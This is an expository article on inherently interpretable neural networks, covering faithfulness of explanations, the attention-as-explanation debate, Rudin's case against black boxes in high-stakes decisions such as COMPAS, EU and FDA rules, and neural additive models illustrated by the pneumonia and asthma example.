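# Inherently interpretable neural networks in science and high-stakes decisions

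## What makes a neural network interpretable by construction

An inherently interpretable neural network is one whose own computation serves as the explanation of its output. Its designers restrict its form before training so that a person can follow that computation. Most neural networks lack this property, so a bank or hospital can record every number inside one and still not know why it produced a particular output. The common remedy is to apply a second method to the trained network to explain its outputs.

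### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into numbers. A lender might use one to estimate whether an applicant will default on a loan, based on three inputs: debt as a share of yearly income, late payments in the past two years, and years in the current job. The network's basic component, a unit, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. With weights of 2, 0.5 and −0.3, an applicant with a debt share of 0.6, two late payments and one year in the job gets 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.9. One unit is easy to follow, but a network stacks units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. With three layers of 300 units, each of the lender's inputs affects the final score through 27 million paths.

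Training sets the weights. The lender runs past applicants through the network and measures how far the outputs are from what happened (the loss). An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and this process repeats many thousands of times. An ordinary loss has no term for whether a unit corresponds to anything a loan officer would recognise.

When the input is raw, such as an X-ray image or the text of a bank statement, most of the layers turn pixels or words into a shorter list of useful features. These ordinary deep layers are called the backbone, and many interpretable designs are built on top of one.

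Comparisons between networks mostly use two measures, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaulted) above a random negative one (a borrower who repaid), so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. When positive cases are rare, a model can have high accuracy and a low AUC. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a rule that gives everyone the same low risk score is 95% accurate and has an AUC of 0.5. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on hospital records to predict diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. All three had accuracies above 0.99, but their AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.86, and the network with the highest accuracy had the lowest AUC. AUC can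 also be misleadingly high. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) mention an example from fertility medicine in which a large number of obvious cases in the sample inflated the reported AUC.

### Black boxes and faithful explanations

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. The lender's network, with its 27 million paths, is the first kind. The three-weight unit would be a black box to applicants if the lender refused to publish it, and redesigning the network would not solve that problem because redesign only addresses complexity.

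A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, an analyst might fit a simple rule to the loan network's decisions and find that the network tends to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. That rule could match nine decisions in ten even though postcode is not an input, because postcode correlates with debt and late payments. The rule would then summarise the outputs well but misdescribe the computation, so it would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation starts from this lack of faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defines as making sense to a domain expert.

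How would one check? Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, propose two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that an explanation predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output score, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. If an explanation attributes 1.0 of the applicant's 1.9 points to the two late payments, setting late payments to zero should lower the score to 0.9. The other condition, validity, requires that the intervention be of a kind that occurred in training. If every past application had the late-payments field filled in, the network's response to a blank field is extrapolation, so it is poor evidence of how late payments ordinarily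 affect the score.

### A definition, and three senses of transparency

Rudin's working definition is that an interpretable model has a constrained form, chosen so that the model is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain. The lender could require, for instance, that the risk score never fall as late payments rise. Rudin's other examples of such structure include additivity, causality and physical laws. She adds that no all-purpose definition can exist, because what counts as interpretable differs from field to field. In the later survey Rudin and colleagues write the idea as a training problem:

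$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to } \text{Constraint}(f)$$

The first term fits the model to past cases $z_i$, as in ordinary training. The penalty grows with undesirable features of the model, such as the number of inputs it uses, and $C$ sets its weight. The constraint excludes some forms of model, and choosing an architecture is itself such a constraint. The appropriate penalty depends on the data. Using few inputs makes a model easier to understand when the data is a table of meaningful columns, but using only a few pixels does not make an image classifier easier to understand.

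This definition works well as advice to a designer, but it gives an outsider less to check, because "useful to someone" is an easy condition to meet. A deep network arguably meets it even if its only constraint is that its output can move in just one direction as late payments increase. Rudin accepts this, and places such models at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum that runs to fully transparent models.

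*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three ways a person can understand a model. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. The lender's single unit easily meets this standard. A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a weight stands for the strength of the link between late payments and default. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for deep networks. Lipton notes that humans have none of these three properties.

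A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model automatically has the other two properties. It seems safer to treat the three as separate questions, because one can compute a four-unit network by hand without knowing what one of its inputs measures or whether a second training run would find the same weights. Researchers can also test some of these properties with people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by how often respondents picked a formula's correct output from several choices, and decomposability by whether they could tell how the formula behaves as one variable changes within an interval. No standard protocol existed for either measurement.

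A network can also be interpretable only in part. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, in which a person can understand the whole calculation, from partially interpretable ones, and they generally prefer the full kind for tables of meaningful inputs. Madsen and colleagues define a model as inherently interpretable only with respect to a stated kind of question, family of interventions and tolerance, and they make no guarantee about every neuron. This definition is modest, and a company wrote it with its own product in mind, but anyone who uses it must say which part of the computation a reader can follow.

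### Ten thousand weights

A linear model with 10,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Each step is easy to understand, but nobody can hold the whole calculation in mind. At five seconds per multiplication, checking the result for one loan applicant by hand would take about fourteen hours. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

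A linear model with 10,000 inputs may still be decomposable, meaning that each of its parts can be explained, provided the inputs are meaningful. Lipton reported in 2016 that Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the American FICO credit score, trained its credit models with logistic regression (a linear model whose output is converted to a probability) and cited interpretability as a motive. Its inputs included late payments and debt ratio. But the meaning of a weight depends on the other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. This makes the weight on late payments hard to interpret in a model with 10,000 inputs, even though it is easy to find.

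Whether a lending model that sums 10,000 weighted inputs is interpretable depends on who needs the explanation. An auditor can check whether postcode has a weight and exactly how large it is, but a rejected applicant would get a list of contributions too long to understand. The lender could instead list the ten largest contributions and the sum of the other 9,990. This shorter account is faithful as long as it includes that sum.

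### A readable layer on an opaque backbone

Suppose the lender now feeds in the full text of bank statements. A deep backbone turns the text into a score for "unstable income" and another for "heavy borrowing", and a final layer multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A loan officer can check the sum but not how the backbone got a score of 0.8 for "unstable income" from the text.

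A linear last step does little on its own to make a whole network interpretable. Most deep classifiers end in one, and it usually adds up hundreds of unnamed features. The lender's network names each score it sums, but a name can be inaccurate, or incomplete when the score carries information beyond what the name describes (leakage).

Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues describe, has this structure at a much larger scale. Between the backbone and the output sits a layer of concepts, which accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and the score of each candidate word splits exactly:

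$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to word $y$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept accounts for. Besides agreement and validity, their definition requires that the concepts take part in the computation (nativeness), that the human descriptions fit them (interpretation), and that the concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, with the residual reported (coverage). The arithmetic secures the exact split. Only evidence from outside the arithmetic can show that a description fits.

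Similarly, many self-interpretable image networks assign contributions to a small set of feature maps extracted by a backbone, and often only approximate the contributions of individual pixels (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*). Only the part of such a network from the feature maps to the output is interpretable.

### Attention weights

Attention gives each position $t$ in the input a non-negative weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one, and passes on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal representation at position $t$. The weights look like a ready-made explanation. If the word "overdraft" in a bank statement gets a weight of 0.7, a reader might naturally conclude that the word led to the refusal.

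Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main networks were recurrent ones, which read a text word by word in both directions. They compared how attention ranked the words with how gradients did, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means identical rankings, the average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts. They also searched for very different attention weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and very often found them. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the substitute weights stressed "was", but the prediction was practically the same. One exception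 among several was hospital notes of diabetic patients, where a few words determine the prediction and changing the attention weights did change the output.

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation result but objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted them separately for every text. This leaves so much freedom that finding different weights with the same output proves little. On some of the datasets, attention also hardly mattered. With uniform weights, performance on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases). Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks adversarially, to reproduce the original outputs with different attention. On film reviews, one such network matched the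 original's performance with clearly different weights, though less extreme ones than the text-by-text search had produced. When they used the weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, the original attention gave an F1 of 0.905 and the adversarial attention 0.700, so the original weights do carry information about which words matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a plausible explanation but say their adversarial results should concern anyone looking for a single faithful one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the attention weights of trained classifiers. They found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator. Attention weights therefore fail the standard of inherent interpretability, which requires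 the computation to be the explanation. They have nativeness, since they help produce the output, but they lack agreement.

Jain and Wallace's data suggest that the recurrent part of the network is the reason. When they replaced it with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correspondence on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The recurrent part is an opaque backbone that mixes information from the whole statement into the representation at the position of "overdraft", so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

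Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers with a single attention layer, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. The hospital study by Fan and colleagues reports that attention, "when leveraged properly", explains clinical predictions faithfully and with little computation, but its attention-based method is a post-hoc explanation because it weights the attention maps by gradients computed on the trained network. They tested six methods by removing the inputs that each had marked as important or unimportant and measuring the drop in the predicted probability. The attention-based method beat four of the other five in at least five of six combinations of network and task, and the fifth in four of six. Raw attention weights were not among the six methods, so the result doesn't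 support reading them directly as explanations.

### Six designs

Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families by the form of their explanations: attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. Sorting the networks by what a reader can inspect gives a slightly different list.

| Design | What the reader is shown | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Additive curves | One curve per input; the heights add up to the score | Why a curve has its shape, and how correlated inputs share the credit |
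| Prototypes | Stored examples, or parts of them, that the new case resembles | How the backbone measures resemblance |
| Named concepts | A value for each named property, and its effect on the output | How raw input becomes a concept value, and what else that value carries |
| Formulas | A short equation | Why this equation and not another that fits about as well |
| Domain wiring | Units and links that follow known biology or physics | Whether a unit's activity matches the thing it is named after |
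| Exact input contributions | One number per pixel or word, adding up to the output | Why the network gives an input that number in this case |

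## The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously harm the person it concerns, such as a refusal of parole or a wrong diagnosis. Rudin argues against using black boxes for such decisions, and her argument comes down to three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box on every input. If it did, it could replace the black box.
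2. People who make or contest high-stakes decisions need faithful reasons, so that they can find errors and weigh facts that are missing from the data.
3. An equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.

It follows that people should use the interpretable model. The argument applies to all kinds of models, and several of Rudin's examples are short rule lists or point scores rather than neural networks. Premise 3 is a claim about accuracy, which Rudin makes most confidently for tabular data with meaningful columns. The other two premises are about explanation.

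### Can an explanation match a black box?

Rudin supports premise 1 by arguing that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

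Disagreements of this kind are fairly easy to catch, because a loan officer can run both models on the same applicant and compare the outputs. Cases where the two models agree for different reasons, as with the rule about postcodes, are harder to notice. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in American data, so a rule based on race could still match their outputs well.

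Premise 1 also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement, such as how much two late payments added to one applicant's score, can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin objects that narrow explanations leave out too much. She shows saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, for one photograph of a dog. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Partial explanations of a black box can be true, but someone has to check each one, and a true one may still leave out too much to be useful.

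### COMPAS and the mistyped form

Rudin's main example for premise 2 is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), keeps the formula secret. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks its documentation describes a model that people could follow if the company published it. That would make COMPAS a black box only because of secrecy, so the example mainly supports publishing formulas. But a secret formula affects the defendant in much the same way as an incomprehensible one.

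The COMPAS questionnaire collects more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of the answers, independently of one another, the chance that a form with 130 answers has no error is $0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$, so about 73% of forms contain at least one. Rudin gives the figure as more than one form in two. With 137 answers, about 40% of forms would have two or more errors, so *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) overstates the problem when it suggests that a 1% rate could put multiple errors on almost every form.

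The company, equivant, disputes the number of inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different critical article, states that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending depends on at most 26 of the items. Both counts may be right. The violence score combines two ages with three subscales, each summarising several answers, and equivant may be counting each subscale as one input. A typing error in any of those answers can still affect the score.

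| Number of answers | Where the number comes from | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Rudin's figure for the questionnaire | 73% |
| 26 | Items behind the violence score | 23% |
| 6 | equivant's count of inputs | 6% |
| 3 | Age, sex and prior offences, for a three-rule alternative | 3% |

At 23%, the example is weaker than Rudin presented it but still worrying. However, the 1% rate is an assumption, and many errors would not change the final score.

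Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues therefore argue that people need to see the formula as well as their inputs. Publishing the formula doesn't prevent typing errors, though. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple and transparent scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander.

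Premise 2 also concerns facts outside the data. COMPAS ignores the current charge, so a defendant in Broward County, Florida, who faced a kidnapping charge but had no earlier offences got the lowest score. Judges are supposed to allow for the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Rudin and colleagues explain in their 2020 rejoinder why even a well-informed judge would struggle. A judge who doesn't know how much age adds to the score cannot tell how much to subtract for a drug treatment programme, and so can only ignore the score or more or less defer to it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which rejected a challenge to COMPAS in 2016, stressed that the score was merely advisory.

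Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in Broward County records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it keeps an extra rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It also proves that no other list scores better on this measure. This took under a minute on the Broward data.

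Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates in Broward County. The records are an unreliable basis for such comparisons because pretrial risk datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors, as *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) shows. The 2020 rejoinder does not recommend using the rules in practice. Their advantage is that people can criticise them. For example, a reader can quickly see that the first rule flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record.

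### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

The best-known analysis of COMPAS is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica. Among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica then fitted a logistic regression that used race, age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later reoffending to predict who got a medium or high score. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score, after controlling for the other factors.

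The second 45% is a relative increase, and it is easy to misread. The regression's coefficient for Black defendants is 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later offence, this raises the predicted chance of a higher score from about 18% to about 26%.

Rudin regards this regression as a post-hoc explanation that predicts COMPAS scores without describing how COMPAS computes them. To support this, Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct how the score depends on age. At any given age, people with no criminal record should have the lowest scores, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the contribution of age alone. Northpointe's documentation gives an equation in which that edge would be a straight line. The actual edge bends, with the score falling by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.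 Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners and left out transformations of the variables, which tends to support the reconstruction.

They then subtracted the age curve from the COMPAS score and trained several models to predict the remainder. Adding race to the inputs reduced the best model's error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica had erred by assuming that the score varies linearly with age.

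ProPublica's published regression puts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so the criticism that it treats age as a straight line is not quite right. But the regression treats everyone within a band alike, and on the reconstructed curve the contribution of age falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45. Since age and race are correlated in these records, the coefficient for race could absorb part of that difference. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify their own account either, because only the company has the formula. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also blamed faulty statistics and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

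A published formula for COMPAS would show whether race is an input and how age affects the score. It would not settle how to judge the false alarm rates of 45% and 23%, which depend on who reoffends as well as on the formula. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS when judged by false alarm rates.

### Objections from medicine

Some medical ethicists reject the idea that high-stakes users need reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a system has proved accurate for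 a specific task, on data from several institutions and in trials against standard care. Requiring an interpretable model as well could lead to more deaths if that model is less accurate, and doctors might mistake its associations for causes.

I think the comparison with drugs is good evidence that a doctor can responsibly use something without knowing its mechanism. It is weaker evidence about errors in individual cases. A trial of aspirin measures its average effect, and the tablets are identical, whereas a risk score depends on data about one person. Proof that COMPAS was accurate on average would not have shown the parole board that Rodríguez's form was wrong.

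Validation can also miss a fault in the model. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. A network using this shortcut could still score well in tests at the same hospital. External validation, on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, might show a drop in accuracy, but somebody would still have to find the cause. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this fault, so she accepts that unfaithful explanations can sometimes help find errors.

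Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods for explaining decisions about individual patients are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make the decisions transparent or reduce bias, as advocates hope they will. They see thorough validation as a more direct way to protect patients. Their criticism of post-hoc methods largely agrees with Rudin's, but they conclude that black boxes should be properly tested rather than replaced.

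The two remedies are compatible, since a hospital can also validate an interpretable model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021, likewise warns against requiring post-hoc explanations, but it supports Rudin's position where procedural fairness matters. In those cases, according to a passage quoted by the news site HealthExec, the best standard is to use interpretable models from the outset, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation against its critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

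### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

Premise 2 assumes that people who can see how a model works will find its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, or saw it as a black box. On ordinary apartments, every version gave the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

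The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom saw no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the clear two-input model were better at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

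The last apartment tested whether people would correct the model's mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that displaying the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price without a model, and seeing the weights then did no harm. The fourth experiment warned half of its 800 participants about the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among those who were warned.

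The participants were lay people guessing apartment prices, and judges or doctors may behave differently. Still, the result is strong evidence against the assumption that showing decision-makers the model will be enough to expose its mistakes. It is much weaker evidence against the value of inspecting a model before it is used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the case the model gets wrong by reading its weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price, which would have been harder with a black box. Premise 2 therefore looks stronger for auditors, and for people like Rodríguez who contest a decision, than for someone working through twelve cases.

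### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety law. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires an interpretable model, and a lender could try to satisfy both with post-hoc explanations.

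The transparency principles that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued with Canadian and British regulators in 2024 are not binding. They encourage manufacturers to communicate a medical device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. The FDA has long accepted opaque models. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial proportion of the AI devices it had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes.

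Rudin made a similar complaint about the EU's earlier data protection law, which in her reading requires an explanation but doesn't make clear whether it must be faithful. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

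## Additive networks with one curve per input

The generalized additive model, which statisticians developed in the 1980s, gives every input its own curve and adds up the heights:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, $b$ is a constant, and each $f_i$ is a shape function, the learned curve that gives one input's contribution. The link function $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the expected outcome is a probability $p$, and $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With this link, the model is logistic regression if every curve is a straight line.

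Suppose a hospital uses such a model to estimate the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. The constant is −3, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7%. One patient's age contributes +1.2, her low blood pressure +0.8 and her fever +0.5, and her other values contribute nothing. The total is −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.5, which converts to a risk of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 38%.

Contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentage points. The fever raises this patient's risk from 27% to 38%, but it would raise the risk of a patient with no other risk factors only from 4.7% to 7.6%. In both cases it multiplies the odds of dying by 1.65. If a doctor changes the temperature in the model to a value where the curve is at zero, the total falls by exactly 0.5, so the curves meet the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues without error.

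### A small network for each curve

Early additive models used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. Later ones used boosted decision trees, which build each curve from many small steps. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input its own small network instead, typically with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. The weights inside these networks are as hard to read as any others. That doesn't matter here, because each network turns one number into one number, and a plot shows everything such a function does. Training adjusts all the small networks together to reduce the error of their sum. (Some other designs put a learned curve on every connection between units.)

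The height of a curve means little without a fixed zero point, because adding 2 to the age curve and subtracting 2 from $b$ changes no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore center each curve by subtracting its average over the training data, and set $b$ so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. A positive contribution then means higher risk than the baseline.

Real risks can jump, for instance at a blood pressure where doctors start a treatment, but ordinary units tend to learn smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own random probability of a positive label. A network with 1,024 ordinary units smoothed over most of the fluctuations, even after 10,000 passes through the data. Their alternative, the exp-centred unit (ExU), computes

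$$h(x) = a\big(e^{w}(x - c)\big)$$

where $w$ and $c$ are learned and $a$ is a simple nonlinear function with a cap on its output. The slope is $e^w$, so raising $w$ from 3 to 4 steepens it from about 20 to about 55. Small changes in a weight can therefore produce a sharp step.

Networks with these units easily fit noise, so the method needs strong regularisation, meaning measures that discourage needless complexity. Agarwal and colleagues use four:

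- dropout, which leaves out random units during training;
- weight decay, which penalises large weights;
- an output penalty on the squared height of each curve, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support something else;
- feature dropout, which leaves out the whole network for a random input.

On intensive care records, ExU networks produced jumpier curves than ordinary ones, but both had an AUC of about 0.83, so accuracy alone could not show which set of jumps was real. Some jumps were artefacts of record-keeping. For example, risk dropped abruptly at a value of 332 on the curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes from air into the blood. Most patients had never had this measurement, and their records held the average, 332, in place of a result. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who seem well, so the patients at 332 were healthier than those with nearby values.

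### Adding pairs of inputs

Bicycle rentals in Washington peak around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but presumably only on working days. A sum of one-input curves cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for 8 a.m. on a Sunday as on a Monday. The usual remedy is to add terms $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ that depend on two inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, so the method must select a few of them.

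In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) select the curves and pairs of inputs in stages. They first train the single curves and drop those that barely vary, keeping the smallest set whose error on held-out data is within 1% of the best. They then fit small trees to the remaining error, one pair of inputs at a time, and keep up to 20 of the pairs that explain it best. Each chosen pair gets its own network. After another round of pruning, they retrain everything together.

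*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) selects pairs of inputs during training. It starts from a network of differentiable decision trees in which each tree draws on a mixture of inputs. Gates gradually sharpen until each tree uses at most two inputs and receives results only from earlier trees that use the same two. In some fields, prior knowledge can narrow the choice of which pairs to include. *GE-IA-NAM*, a model of patient survival, has separate small networks for genes, for environmental factors and for combinations of one gene with one environmental factor.

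A pair term can also absorb the single curves, since a function of hour and weekday can include any function of hour. The same model could then appear with a large hour curve or with none. GAMI-Net discourages this with a penalty on the overlap between a curve $f_j$ and a pair term that contains the same input:

$$\Omega = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum f_j(x_j)\, f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)\right|$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ training cases. NODE-GAM instead uses a procedure called purification, which moves whatever a single curve can express out of the pair terms and leaves the predictions unchanged.

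On the bicycle data, Chang and colleagues found a typical error of 100.7 with single curves, 49.8 with pairs of inputs and 36.2 with the unrestricted tree network. The differences were much smaller on hospital data. In predicting deaths in intensive care, AUC was 0.832 with single curves, 0.846 with pairs and 0.843 with the unrestricted network.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that learns readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

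The pattern was real because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the treatment that made the risk low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to find other patterns of this kind, such as one that classed pregnant women as low-risk. So they decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression.

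Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. It used 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs. Its curves came from boosted trees, not a neural network. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and a doctor could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

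This case is the standard example of what additive models are good for, although the additive model was not the first to reveal the pattern. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its "curve" is two points, and a logistic regression shows the same thing in one weight. The additive model did reveal problems that the original project had not recognised. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, because somebody had coded them all as zero, for "normal". Anything the curve shows in that range is therefore extrapolation.

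In each of these examples, the reader needed enough medical knowledge to see that a curve looked wrong. A misleading curve with a plausible shape would be much harder to notice. Models with many curves are also harder to check. A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For that model, they sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's prediction and examined the largest six, much like the lender's list of ten.

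### An outcome that depends only on a combination

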